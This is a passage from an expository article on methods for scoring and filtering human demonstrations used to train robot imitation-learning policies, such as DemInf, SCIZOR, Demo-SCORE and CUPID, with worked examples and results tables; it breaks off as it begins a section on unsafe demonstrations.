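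Consistency is harder to measure in people's recordings. Belkhale and colleagues grouped nearby states and calculated the variance of the actions in each group. On the Square task, the variance was 0.062 for the "better" operators, 0.099 for the "okay" ones and 0.061 for the "worse" ones, so the weakest pair looked as consistent as the strongest. But the researchers had seen the weakest pair grasp the nut in several different places. They suspect that comparing single actions misses such differences, which play out over many steps. Average recording length ranked the three groups correctly.

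### Predictable but varied

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, propose a score called DemInf that combines predictability with variety. It estimates the mutual information between states and actions, meaning how much knowing the state helps to predict the action:

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

H(A) is the entropy of all the actions in the dataset taken together, and H(A|S) is the average entropy once the state is known.

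Suppose the gripper is left of the microwave's handle in half the recorded pairs and right of it in the other half, and the only commands are "left" and "right". The table gives the three quantities, in bits, for four demonstrators.

| Behaviour | H(A) | H(A) given S | I(S;A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards the handle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Moves towards it 80% of the time | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
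| Always moves left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always moves away from the handle | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row shows why the formula includes H(A). Someone who always moves left is perfectly predictable, but a policy that copied them would ignore the handle. The fourth row shows a limit of the method. Moving away from the handle gets the maximum score because mutual information doesn't depend on the goal. Hejna and colleagues therefore assume that every demonstration completes the task.

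Real states hardly ever repeat exactly, so DemInf has to estimate these quantities from similar ones. It uses neural networks to compress each state and each short run of actions into a few numbers. For each pair, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest pair, counting a pair as near only if both its state and its actions are near. It then counts the states within that distance, nₛ, and the actions within it, nₐ. The pair's score, leaving out constants, is

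−ψ(nₛ + 1) − ψ(nₐ + 1)

where ψ is a function close to the natural logarithm. If people acted alike in similar states, the k-th pair is close by, both counts are small and the score is high. If they acted differently, the search has to go further and takes in many states with unrelated actions.

DemInf averages the scores over each demonstration and drops the demonstrations with the lowest averages. Hejna and colleagues advise against dropping individual state-action pairs, because even experts are hard to predict at important moments. In the "better" operators' Square recordings, the scores were lowest around the grasp, so filtering by pair might remove the grasp and keep the easy approach before it.

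With camera images, filtering by DemInf improved on the full dataset by over 10% on robomimic's drinks can task. On Square, it was the only method tested that beat the full dataset. It also identified the recordings with poor grades from the RoboCrowd café more reliably than the alternatives, several of which barely beat random selection. On a real robot arm, where operators had deliberately made half the demonstrations badly, training on the half DemInf selected worked better than training on a random half on both tasks. But on the harder task, putting a pen in a cup, training on all the data worked slightly better than using DemInf's selection.

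Pauses can raise the score without making the demonstration better. Suppose the demonstrator from the first row also stops at the edge of the counter, and these pauses make up 5% of all pairs. Each pair contributes to the mutual information the log₂ of a ratio, the action's probability in that state divided by its overall probability. For a pause this is log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits, against 1.1 bits for a move towards the handle. A longer rest at the counter would therefore raise the recording's average. Hejna and colleagues recommend removing pauses before scoring.

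### Measuring the motion

Unlike DemInf, which compares each recording with the rest of the dataset, measures of motion need only the recording itself, usually just the gripper's path. The two simplest are path length, the total distance the gripper travels, and average jerk. Contributors who wander or retry have long paths, and those who start and stop suddenly have high jerk. Both measures can be unfair, because path length also depends on where the objects start, and someone who follows the same path in twice the time has only an eighth of the jerk.

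Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, cite a 2025 study by Sakr and colleagues in which measures of this kind predicted 70% to 89% of robots' task success rates. Their own framework, RINSE, adds two more elaborate measures. The first is spectral arc length (SAL), which researchers in rehabilitation use to assess patients' arm movements. It breaks the gripper's speed over time into waves of different frequencies f, takes the logarithm L of each wave's strength, and measures the length of the curve that joins them:

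SAL = −Σₖ √((fₖ − fₖ₋₁)² + (Lₖ − Lₖ₋₁)²)

The sum runs over T/2 frequencies. The score is near zero for a few clean strokes and becomes more negative as many small hesitations make the curve longer and more jagged.

The second measure, trajectory-envelope distance (TED), splits the recording wherever the gripper opens or closes and fits a smooth curve to each piece. The score is the average gap between the recorded motion and these curves. Splitting the recording keeps the sudden change of motion at a grasp from counting as shakiness.

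Kulkarni and colleagues connect smoothness to action consistency through the squared-error loss. They split the loss into the policy's error and a noise floor, which is the variance of the demonstrators' actions in the same state. If half the demonstrators move 2 millimetres and half move 4, a prediction of 3 is off by 1 millimetre every time, however long training lasts. Removing shaky recordings lowers this floor if shaky demonstrators are also inconsistent. But it also leaves less training data, so whether it helps depends on which effect is larger.

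The table gives success rates for diffusion policies. The first three tasks are from robomimic, and the last two used a real arm.

| Task | Recordings kept | TED | SAL | All recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, mixed operators | 50 of 300 | 75% | 72% | 76% |
| Tool hanging, proficient operators | 100 of 200 | 58% | 71% | 63% |
| Two-arm transport, mixed operators | 50 of 300 | 46% | 55% | 39% |
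| Pushing a block | 100 of 200 | 88% | 84% | 68% |
| Pick and place | 40 of 80 | 76% | 68% | 76% |

Training on a sixth of the recordings matched or nearly matched training on the full set on Square and beat it on the transport task. Neither measure was best in every case, so a developer would have to know in advance which to use. For the real arm, Kulkarni and colleagues also trained on random subsets of the same size, which gave 59% on block pushing and 55% on pick and place. The ranking therefore helped on those tasks, although each figure for a filtered set comes from only 25 trials.

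They acknowledge that smooth motion can still be poor. For example, an arm that swings smoothly past a child's face would score well on every measure here.

### A stopwatch in disguise

SAL adds up T/2 terms, so a longer recording tends to get a worse score even if its motion is equally smooth. Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, tested how much this matters on robomimic's recordings. The figures below are the probability that a measure ranks a random recording by a "better" operator above a random one by a "worse" operator, so guessing would score 0.5.

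| Measure | Can, all lengths | Can, 140–175 steps | Square, all lengths | Square, 200–240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | 0.952 | 0.628 | 0.898 | 0.480 |
| Mean jerk | 0.584 | 0.896 | 0.431 | 0.896 |
| Duration alone | 0.957 | 0.485 | 0.936 | 0.407 |

Across recordings of all lengths, SAL was no better a guide to quality than the recording's length. Among recordings of similar length, SAL lost most or all of its advantage over chance, while jerk became a good guide. These similar-length groups are small, and the one for the Can task contains only seven recordings by "worse" operators. But the same pattern appeared on both tasks, and dividing SAL by the recording's length also brought it close to chance.

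A demonstration's duration is a reasonable clue to the contributor's skill, and a developer can measure it directly. But judging demonstrations by duration selects for speed, so it would penalize a contributor who deliberately moves slowly near a hot dish.

Measures of motion can also rank failed attempts above successful ones. Bassi scored 3,900 machine-generated attempts at the Can task, all 150 steps long, of which 18.4% succeeded. The probability of ranking a success above a failure was 0.706 for jerk, 0.454 for SAL and 0.376 for TED. TED tended to rank failures higher because many of them were small hovering movements, which a smooth curve follows closely, whereas a successful grasp needs larger movements.

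On the Can task, Bassi's cloned policies succeeded 24% of the time when trained on recordings selected by TED and 36% when trained on a random selection of the same size. Kulkarni and colleagues intended TED for recordings that have already passed a success check, and Bassi had to rebuild it from their description. Still, the result is a reason not to use TED on unchecked data. Selecting by jerk made no clear difference to ordinary cloning but improved a diffusion policy.

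### Recordings by lay users

In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) report the most striking gains from a motion measure. They score each demonstration by the total spectral power of the gripper's path. They reason that corrections and oscillations add power at high frequencies, so the recordings with the most power should be removed. Ranking a dataset takes about 10 seconds, compared with five hours for DemInf and six for CUPID, which estimates each demonstration's effect on the trained policy.

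Sojib and colleagues tested the score on robomimic's multi-human data and on a dataset recorded by 15 lay users, with 300 demonstrations per task. They removed half of each dataset and trained diffusion policies three times. "State" means the policy receives exact object positions from the simulator, and "image" means it receives only camera images.

| Data and input | Task | Unfiltered | Human grades | DemInf | CUPID | Spectral power |
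|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic, state | Can | 91% | 100% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Robomimic, state | Square | 87% | 85% | 89% | 77% | 90% |
| Lay users, state | Can | 31% | 71% | 78% | 21% | 86% |
| Lay users, state | Square | 44% | 73% | 66% | 27% | 79% |
| Robomimic, image | Can | 97% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Robomimic, image | Square | 87% | 90% | 87% | 87% | 85% |
| Lay users, image | Can | 5% | 27% | 21% | 19% | 21% |
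| Lay users, image | Square | 21% | 29% | 28% | 8% | 34% |

On robomimic, there was little room for improvement. On lay users' recordings of the Can task, success rose from 31% to 86% with state inputs, a very large gain for a method that uses so few resources. With images, it rose only from 5% to 21%. The image results are more relevant to home robots, which have to work from cameras.

The researchers also tested the method at a retirement facility, where five people taught a real robot arm to open a microwave. Four were aged 79 to 86, and the fifth gave no age. After practising for 30 minutes, they gave 92 demonstrations in total. For each person, the researchers fine-tuned π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy, on all of the demonstrations and, separately, on the 60% that each method ranked highest. They ran each resulting policy 20 times.

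| Participant | All demonstrations | DemInf | Spectral power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 50% | 55% |
| 2 | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 4 | 35% | 15% | 40% |
| 5 | 10% | 35% | 15% |
| Mean | 15% | 27% | 38% |

For participants 4 and 5, the gain from spectral power was one extra success in 20 attempts, which means little. Across all five, the average gain of 23 points is about three times its standard error, so filtering probably helped. The 11-point lead over DemInf is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 9 points and could easily be due to chance.

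### What does total power measure?

Judging by its formula, the score may work for a different reason from the one Sojib and colleagues give. The discrete Fourier transform turns each coordinate of the gripper's position, x(1) to x(T), into T waves with strengths X(0) to X(T−1). The score W adds up |X(k)|² over every wave and all three coordinates, so it includes the slow waves that describe the overall path as well as the fast ones that describe shaking.

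Parseval's theorem, a standard result about Fourier transforms, gives this total without calculating any waves:

Σₖ |X(k)|² = T Σₜ x(t)²

With just two positions, 1 and 3, the strengths are 4 and 2 in size, so the left side is 16 + 4 = 20. The right side is 2 × (1 + 9) = 20. Adding up the three coordinates gives

W = T² × m

where m is the gripper's average squared distance from the origin of the coordinate system.

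The order of the positions has dropped out. If someone shuffled a smooth recording so that the gripper jumped about at random, W would stay exactly the same. Real shaking does add a little, because it slightly increases m, but other differences can easily swamp it. Take a smooth demonstration of 200 steps with the gripper about 50 centimetres from the origin:

| Demonstration | T | m (cm²) | W |
|---|---|---|---|
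| Smooth | 200 | 2,500 | 100 million |
| Same path with about 1 cm of random shaking | 200 | 2,501 | 100.04 million |
| Same smooth path, half the speed | 400 | 2,500 | 400 million |

The slow, smooth demonstration gets by far the worst score.

This result depends on the constant in front of the sum, and Sojib and colleagues write only that power is "proportional to" |X(k)|². If they divided by T, a common convention, W would be T × m, and halving the speed would double the score instead of quadrupling it. Dividing by T² would remove the effect of duration but leave m, so moving the origin could change the ranking even if the motion stayed the same. If they also subtracted the average position, the score would measure how widely the gripper's positions were spread, still regardless of their order. To isolate shaking, they would have to leave out the low frequencies or give them less weight.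 Their code may do something like this, but the paper doesn't describe such a step.

The filter did improve the trained policies, but it may have done so largely by removing long recordings. The lay users' recordings were long and full of trial and error, and in robomimic duration alone identifies the weaker operators well. Sojib and colleagues found that filtering by their score kept better-graded demonstrations than filtering by path length or jerk, but they didn't compare it with filtering by duration. A developer could make that comparison by training on the shorter half of her recordings.

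### Better than human grades?

On the Can task with state inputs, filtering lay users' demonstrations by spectral power gave 86% success, while filtering them by human quality grades gave 71%. It is odd that a simple formula did better, since Sojib and colleagues call the human grades an "oracle".

The grades are 3 for better, 2 for okay and 1 for worse. If each is equally common, as in robomimic, keeping half of 300 demonstrations by grade means keeping all 100 "better" ones and 50 of the "okay" ones. Their average grade is (100 × 3 + 50 × 2)/150 = 2.67, the highest possible. The half selected by spectral power also averaged 2.67, so it must also contain every "better" demonstration and can differ only in which "okay" ones it includes.

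The 15-point gap must then come from that choice or from chance, and repeated training runs varied by only about two points. The human grades don't distinguish between "okay" demonstrations, whereas the formula ranks them all, perhaps by length. The result therefore suggests that a three-level grade is too coarse when the cut-off falls within a level, but it doesn't show that the graders misjudged anyone.

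### Learning to grade

Researchers can also use grades to train a scorer for ungraded recordings. *Learning to Discern* (Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such method, L2D, which cuts each demonstration into short segments and adds to every state its relative position in the recording, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The position matters because the same movement can be sensible early in a task and a sign of trouble later.

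A neural network then learns to score segments by comparing them in pairs. If one segment comes from a better-graded demonstration, it should get the higher score. For a new recording, L2D assigns each segment to the grade whose typical scores it fits best and ranks the recording by its share of "good" segments.

In a test on Square, L2D trained on 150 graded demonstrations, split equally among six operators, and ranked the other 150. It found 43 of the 50 best, while random selection would find about 17. Kuhar and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the graded demonstrations came from three operators and the rest from the other three. The full method produced a gap between the scores of good and bad demonstrations about six times as large as pairwise comparisons alone did.

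Both tests used grades for half the dataset, which is far more than a buyer of a million recordings could afford. The pairwise training also treats every segment of a poor demonstration as worse than every segment of a good one, so a clean grasp counts as a bad example if the demonstrator later drops the bowl.

### Scoring progress

SCIZOR, a method from Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SCIZOR*, needs no grades and can remove part of a demonstration. It trains a neural network to look at two camera pictures from a recording and estimate how much time passed between them. The network learns how quickly the task usually advances. For each two-second stretch, the score is

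V = elapsed time − estimated time

If a contributor fumbles with a microwave's handle for two seconds, but the pictures before and after look half a second apart, SCIZOR gives that stretch a score of 1.5, the difference between the two times. This suggests that the contributor made little progress. SCIZOR spreads the score over the actions in the stretch, then averages each action's score with the mean for the whole demonstration. It removes actions that score above a threshold, as well as stretches that nearly duplicate others in both appearance and action.

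One step in the calculation could penalise recoveries. As printed, the formula adds a discounted share of the earlier actions' scores to each action's score, so a good retreat after a missed grasp is partly blamed for the miss. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues say this step passes blame back to the actions that led to the trouble, which would require the formula to add the scores of later actions instead.

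The table gives the change in success, in percentage points, compared with training on all the data.

| Dataset | Share of data removed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Robomimic, mixed operators | 29.6% | 5.4 |
| Open X-Embodiment, pooled from many laboratories | 15.8% | 8.1 |
| Sirius-Fleet, robot runs with human corrections | 7.9% | 32.9 |

The researchers chose the thresholds using results on the first two datasets, so those gains are probably a little optimistic. The largest gain came on the third, Sirius-Fleet, which they didn't use to choose the thresholds. SCIZOR also beat DemInf by 19.2 points on Sirius-Fleet, but didn't beat it on robomimic. Zhang and colleagues say this is because quality in Sirius-Fleet varies within a recording, while robomimic's operators differ in overall skill, so removing whole demonstrations works well there.

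SCIZOR learns what normal progress looks like from the recordings themselves, so it assumes that most of them are good. If nearly every contributor fumbles with the handle for two seconds, fumbling becomes the normal pace and gets a low suboptimality score. The method also assumes that a task advances steadily. Zhang and colleagues give stirring food and waiting for it to cook as exceptions. When someone heats soup, the recording hardly changes while the microwave runs, so SCIZOR could remove most of the wait. A policy trained on the rest might open the door too early.

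## Can the trained policy show which demonstrations hurt it?

Smoothness, predictability and steady progress are properties of a recording, and a developer who filters by them assumes that such recordings train better policies. She can avoid this assumption by defining a demonstration's quality as its effect on the policy. If J(D) is the policy's success rate after training on the whole dataset D, the value of demonstration i is

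value(i) = J(D) − J(D without i)

A demonstration with a negative value is harmful, however well the person performed it. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. A careful person can do this, but a robot that copies the grasp a little less precisely may drop the spoon. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, a two-armed robot fits a peg into a socket, and some demonstrations hold the parts in a way that can block the overhead camera's view. These demonstrations all succeed, but a policy that relies on the camera may fail.

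Measuring these values exactly would take far too much training and testing. With 300 demonstrations, the developer would have to train 300 more policies, each with one demonstration missing. Removing one demonstration probably changes the success rate by less than a percentage point, and measuring a rate of about 80% to within one point takes roughly 6,000 robot runs for each policy. The total would be 1.8 million runs, so practical methods estimate the values instead.

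### Learning from the robot's failures

Chen and colleagues' method, Demo-SCORE, looks for demonstrations that resemble the policy's own failures. It starts from a dataset in which every demonstration succeeded.

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and save several versions of it during training.
2. Run each saved version and record whether each run succeeded.
3. Train a small neural network, the classifier, on the runs of each version except the last. From a single state, it estimates the probability that the run will succeed.
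4. Test these classifiers on the last version's runs and keep the most accurate one.
5. Apply it to every state in each original demonstration and average the results.
6. Discard demonstrations whose average falls below a threshold, and train a new policy on the rest.

The threshold is the classifier's average output on the runs it was trained on. Suppose this is 0.55. If demonstrations that grip a microwave's handle from the side average 0.7 and those that grip it from above average 0.4, the method discards the ones from above, because the robot tended to fail from those positions.

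Step 4 prevents the classifier from learning the peculiarities of one version of the policy. On a version of robomimic's Square task, the final policy succeeded 94.4% of the time with this step and 88.5% without it. Training on all the demonstrations gave 79.9%. An older method, which adds the policy's successful runs to the training data, gave 88.2%.

Chen and colleagues report that Demo-SCORE beat training on all the demonstrations by 15 to 35 percentage points across the mixtures in their two simulated tasks. On a real two-armed robot, the gains were 15 to 40 points across four tasks, with 30 trials per policy. The tasks were putting a spoon in a rack, moving a chocolate bar between plates, picking up a marker pen, and picking up a strawberry. Demo-SCORE mostly discarded demonstrations in which the robot approached the strawberry from above or gripped the pen by the edge of its cap.

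These datasets contained deliberate differences in strategy. The simulated datasets included demonstrations by programs, and the researchers chose a variety of grasps for the real ones. A fifth task, filling a cup with jelly beans, provides a better test of non-expert data. Its dataset combined 124 crowdsourced demonstrations with 100 by experts, all from Mirchandani and colleagues. The policy trained on all the demonstrations never completed the whole task, so the classifier learned from the share of the task's five subtasks completed in each run. Training on the filtered data raised the average share from 27% to 49%, and the policy completed the whole task in 20% of runs, which is only about five or six successes.

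### Estimating the effect of one demonstration

Demo-SCORE finds demonstrations that look like the policy's failures, but it doesn't establish that those demonstrations caused the failures. Influence functions, a tool from 1970s statistics, address the cause more directly. They estimate, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight.

Let θ be the model's parameters, f a result the developer cares about, and ℓ(z) the loss on training example z. The influence of z on f is

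I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The gradient ∇ℓ(z) shows how the loss on z changes as the parameters change. The Hessian, H, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how sharply that loss curves. Adding weight to z shifts the parameters by −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), and ∇f converts this shift into a change in the result. Each of the n examples in the dataset has a weight of 1/n, so the estimated effect of removing z is −I(z)/n.

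A model with one parameter shows how this works. Suppose four people record the actions 0, 0, 0 and 1 in the same state, and the policy outputs one number, θ, to minimise average squared error. The best value is the mean, 0.25. To estimate the effect of removing the last action:

- The loss on it is (θ − 1)², so its gradient is 2 × (0.25 − 1) = −1.5.
- The second derivative of the average loss is 2.
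- The result of interest is θ itself, so its gradient is 1.

The influence is −1 × (1/2) × (−1.5) = 0.75, so the estimated effect of removal is −0.75/4 = −0.1875. The estimated new output is therefore 0.0625, but refitting to the remaining three actions gives exactly 0.

The estimate is too small because it uses only the slope at the current fit, and removing one of four examples is a large change. In this model, the estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the true change, so the error is 25% with four examples and 0.3% with 300.

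Neural networks add other errors. Their loss isn't quadratic, training rarely reaches its exact minimum, and the full Hessian is too large to compute. Developers therefore have to use approximations, which they can judge only by whether policies trained on the selected demonstrations perform better.

### Credit for successes, blame for failures

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that applies influence functions to the success of whole runs. The developer cannot differentiate success directly because it depends on physical events, such as whether a door opens, for which they have no formula. The method instead uses a standard result from reinforcement learning that requires only the probabilities the policy gave to its actions and the outcome of each run.

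Each run τ gets a return R(τ) of +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The score of a demonstration is

score = average over runs of (R(τ)/T) × Σ Σ I(demonstration pair → run action)

The two sums cover every state-action pair in the run and every pair in the demonstration. Each term is the influence of one demonstration pair on the log-probability of one action the robot took, and T is the length of the run.

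Suppose the developer has one successful run and one failed run. Demonstration A's total influence, divided by T, is 3 on the successful run's actions and 1 on the failed run's, so its score is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. For demonstration B, the corresponding values are 1 and 4, so its score is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. CUPID would remove B first because B raised the likelihood of the failed run's actions more than that of the successful run's.

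Agia and colleagues tested the method on three robomimic tasks with demonstrations from people of mixed skill, which they scored using 100 runs. The benefit of filtering depended heavily on the task. On Lift, the easiest, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance. On Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. Filtering helped on Transport, which requires two arms to work together. The best policy there was trained on demonstrations chosen by combining CUPID's score with a measure of how erratic each demonstration's influence was. It beat the published diffusion policy with less than a third of the 300 demonstrations.

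DemInf, the mutual information score, selected demonstrations with higher human grades than CUPID did, but policies trained on CUPID's selections were as good or better. In three of five comparisons, the combined score beat a filter that used the human grades. So the demonstrations that people rate highest aren't always the most useful for training. But on weaker data recorded by lay users, CUPID lowered success in most of Sojib and colleagues' tests.

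Agia and colleagues also tested CUPID on a real robot arm. They used 25 runs per task to score the demonstrations and 25 to test each policy. In a rope-tying task, the 160 demonstrations ranged from steady motion to repeated retries. CUPID improved success on this task by 38%, averaged across the results from removing old demonstrations and from choosing new ones.

Smooth demonstrations hurt the policy in another task, where the robot had to move a bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations a person slid the bin there in one movement, and in 40 they picked it up and put it down in front of the shelf first. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every time. CUPID traced these failures to the sliding demonstrations and removed many of them, and the new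 policies succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. DemInf did not help, because it gave low scores to the more varied pick-and-place movements. Demo-SCORE couldn't be used, because it requires successful runs as well as failures.

### Correct recordings, wrong lesson

Demonstrations can together teach a spurious cue even when no single recording is at fault. A spurious cue is a feature that happens to accompany an action in the training data without being a reason for it. Agia and colleagues created this problem in a task where the robot takes a book from a shelf. The robot should pull the book out horizontally if it stands alone, but vertically if another book lies on top, so that the upper book doesn't fall.

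| Background | Book alone, horizontal pull | Book on top, vertical pull |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 20 |
| Dark | 0 | 40 |

All 120 demonstrations used the correct movement. But three quarters of those with a white background showed a horizontal pull, so a policy could learn to respond to the background instead of the upper book. In tests with a white background, the original policy succeeded 44% of the time and often pulled horizontally and dropped the upper book.

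CUPID removed many of the horizontal pulls with a white background, which weakened the link between colour and movement and raised success to 84%. With 25 trials per policy, a gain this large is hard to attribute to chance. The deleted recordings would all have passed a success check, an expert review and smoothness scoring.

Demo-SCORE appeared to treat the upper book as the cause of failure because it was present in the failed runs. Discarding the demonstrations that showed the book would have left the robot with even fewer examples of the correct response. However, the comparison was somewhat unfair to Demo-SCORE. To keep the number of runs equal, the researchers used only one version of the policy, so they couldn't test the classifier on another version's runs.

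### Trusted recordings in place of test runs

*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) selects recordings without running the robot. It needs a few trusted demonstrations of the target task, held out of training, and scores other recordings by how much they help the policy predict the actions in the held-out demonstrations. It assumes that a dataset's effect is the sum of its recordings' effects, and estimates those effects in either of two ways.

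One way to find harmful demonstrations is to train many policies on random subsets of the recordings and fit a linear regression. A test on a simulated benchmark with 50 tasks used 10,000 small policies, each trained on a random tenth of the recordings, so each recording was used to train about 1,000 policies. A recording gets a high score if policies trained with it predict the trusted actions better than those trained without it. This took 60 to 70 hours on a single graphics processor, or about 23 seconds per policy, and the same policies served all 50 tasks. For larger networks, the method instead computes how the final prediction loss depends on each recording's weight by differentiating through the last 100 steps of training.

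A low prediction loss doesn't guarantee success, so Dass and colleagues compared selecting demonstrations by prediction loss with selecting them by the policy's actual success on four of the simulated tasks. Selecting by loss led to only slightly less success. On one task, the policy trained on the demonstrations selected by loss succeeded about seven times as often as one trained on all of them. That dataset contained many poor attempts by a partly trained program, so there was a lot to gain from selection.

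DataMIL's purpose also differs somewhat from CUPID's. It searches a large collection for recordings that help with a new task, and most of what it leaves out may be irrelevant rather than badly performed. In four real-robot settings, DataMIL selected at most 1% of a collection from many laboratories. The resulting policies succeeded 61.0% of the time on average, compared with 40.0% for the best alternative and 30.9% for random selection. On ten simulated household tasks, its lead over the best alternative was much smaller (37.8% against 36.4%), and it was best on only two.

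Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) also use trusted demonstrations in *Quality over Quantity*, but they found that summing a recording's influence over all of them gave unstable scores. Much of a trusted demonstration may be unrelated to the action being scored. For instance, the score for an example of reaching shouldn't depend much on how that example affects the way the policy turns a screw.

The method therefore uses the largest influence on any single trusted pair. It measures influence by the similarity between two gradients, on a scale from −1 to 1, and leaves out the Hessian. Suppose a good reaching action has a similarity of 0.9 with one of ten trusted pairs and −0.2 with each of the others. Its average is −0.09, so it would rank below an unremarkable action with a similarity of 0.1 to all ten. With the maximum, the good action scores 0.9 and the unremarkable one 0.1. But an action can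 also score well by matching one trusted pair even if it makes the policy worse on the rest.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on robomimic demonstrations of a drinks can task, 100 successful and 100 deliberately failed, with ten successful ones as the trusted set. Of the state-action pairs the method kept, 99.4% came from successes. The trained policy succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best alternative. On a real arm picking up a banana, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%. In both tests the researchers gave the method the number of successful demonstrations. A success checker could also have removed these failures, so the results don't show how well the method detects clumsy successes.

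On the banana task, using the maximum gave better selections and a better policy than averaging. Lee and colleagues did not compare their method directly with CUPID or DataMIL, so it isn't clear whether those methods would benefit from the same change.

The researchers also disagree about how much of a recording to judge at once. When Lee and colleagues selected individual pairs, they kept too many grasps and lost reaching movements and less common strategies, so they average the scores over whole demonstrations. On five simulated tasks, Dass and colleagues got their best results with 15-step segments, but they used whole demonstrations for the much larger collection, where estimates for short segments were too noisy. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, removing segments worked about as well as removing whole demonstrations.

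### What each method needs

The table lists what the researchers used to select demonstrations. All four methods also require training the final policy, and the developer still has to test it on a robot.

| Method | Robot runs | Labels or trusted data | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo-SCORE | 80 to 400 simulated, 100 to 125 real | Outcome of each run | One policy and several small classifiers |
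| CUPID | 100 simulated, 25 real | Outcome of each run | One policy, plus about as much again for the scores |
| DataMIL | None | 5 to 40 demonstrations of the target task | Several times the cost of training a policy |
| Quality over Quantity | None, or 20 in one test | 10 to 20 successful demonstrations, or outcomes of runs | One policy, plus a gradient for each state-action pair |

If each run and reset together take a minute, CUPID's 25 runs take less than half an hour and Demo-SCORE's 125 take about two hours. DataMIL needs less of an operator's time but far more computing. It took three to four days on four A100 graphics processors to process a collection of 300,000 recordings. Lee and colleagues reduced their computation by calculating gradients for only part of the network, which selected demonstrations about as accurately as using the whole network.

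Demo-SCORE's threshold determines how many demonstrations it removes. On the Square task, it removed between 16% and 67% of them, depending on the mixture. The other three methods only rank the demonstrations, so a developer has to try removing different amounts and train a policy for each.

### Dangerous runs

Demo-SCORE and CUPID require running a policy that may have learned from bad demonstrations. When the policy failed in the book task, a book fell, but a failure in a kitchen could spill hot soup on someone. Dass and colleagues call real-world runs "often dangerous", which is one reason DataMIL doesn't use them.

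Agia and colleagues point out that developers already run their policies to evaluate them, and CUPID can use the same runs. It needs few runs because the developer only has to rank the demonstrations, not measure each one's effect precisely. The rankings settled after 25 to 50 runs on Lift and Square and 50 to 100 on Transport. A developer could also stop a run before it does damage. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors that detect an impending failure from inconsistent behaviour or a lack of progress.

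Trusted demonstrations remove the danger during selection, but a skilled person has to provide them. If that person has a bad habit, such as pulling a door without pressing its release button, the method will favor recordings that show the same habit.

### A score for one policy and one test

A demonstration's score depends on the policy and on the test conditions. The sliding demonstrations were harmful only because the researchers had changed the bin's weight, and CUPID could detect this only because the test runs used the changed bin. On robomimic's Square task, the weakest operators' recordings lowered the success of a policy without memory but raised that of a policy with memory.

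Scores can still carry over from one policy to another. Agia and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a large general-purpose robot policy, on data that CUPID had selected for small diffusion policies, and π0 improved on both the rope and bin tasks. Both datasets had flaws that would probably hurt any policy, though, so scores that depend on subtler differences between demonstrations may not carry over as well.

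The scores are also a poor basis for judging contributors. Suppose again that Ana steers left around a box (−1) and Bo and Cleo steer right (+1). If half the data comes from Ana, a policy that averages the two actions hits the box. If the trusted demonstration goes right, Ana's action has an influence of +2 on the loss for that demonstration and Bo's has an influence of −2, so the developer should remove Ana's recordings. If the trusted demonstration goes left, the signs swap and she should remove Bo's and Cleo's. Removing either set would stop the collisions without showing that anyone had driven badly. A developer can reasonably leave out Ana's recordings for this policy, but she shouldn't withhold Ana's pay.

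Adding up individual scores can also be misleading. If two demonstrations show the same recovery from a missed grasp, removing either one may do no harm, because the policy can still learn the recovery from the other. Both would get low scores, but if a developer removed both, the policy would no longer learn the recovery. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that CUPID ignores such interactions.

### Rare but correct strategies

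A policy may fail at a strategy because the strategy is unreliable, or because the policy has seen too few examples of it. Demo-SCORE can't distinguish these causes. If three of 100 demonstrations use a careful two-handed grip, the robot may copy it badly, and the classifier will learn to associate that grip with failure. Removing the three demonstrations could improve the success rate on the current test while leaving the robot unable to lift a heavier bowl.

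Rare strategies are sometimes worth keeping. In the bin task, CUPID kept more demonstrations of the less common strategy, but only because the test included a situation where the common one failed. Before deleting a rare strategy, a developer could collect more examples of it and see whether the robot succeeds more often.

Chen and colleagues accept that their filter may reduce the range of states in a policy's training data. They recommend it for the last stage of training on a particular task, but not for earlier stages, where a policy may benefit from more varied demonstrations.

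## How are unsafe demonstrations found?

A driver who runs a red light on an empty street may arrive early by a smooth, direct route. A success checker accepts the recording, and a filter that favours short or smooth recordings ranks it above one of a driver who stopped. Demo-SCORE and CUPID are unlikely to remove it either, because a robot that copies this driver will usually arrive. Most of these checks would rank a beginner who stalls twice and arrives ten minutes late below the driver who ran the light, even though the beginner endangered no one.

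Unsafe recordings can look better than safe ones when judged by reward. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, sorted recordings of six simulated tasks by how badly they broke a safety rule. In all six, the least safe recordings earned more reward on average than the safest. In one task, a four-legged body must run as fast as it can without exceeding a speed limit. The unsafe recordings averaged a reward of 2,865 and the safe ones 1,865, so a developer who kept only the recordings with the highest reward would favour the unsafe ones.

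### A limit on total cost

Researchers usually define safety with a constrained Markov decision process. Each step earns a reward, r(s, a), for progress on the task and incurs a cost, c(s, a), for danger. A policy is safe if its expected total cost stays within a limit, b:

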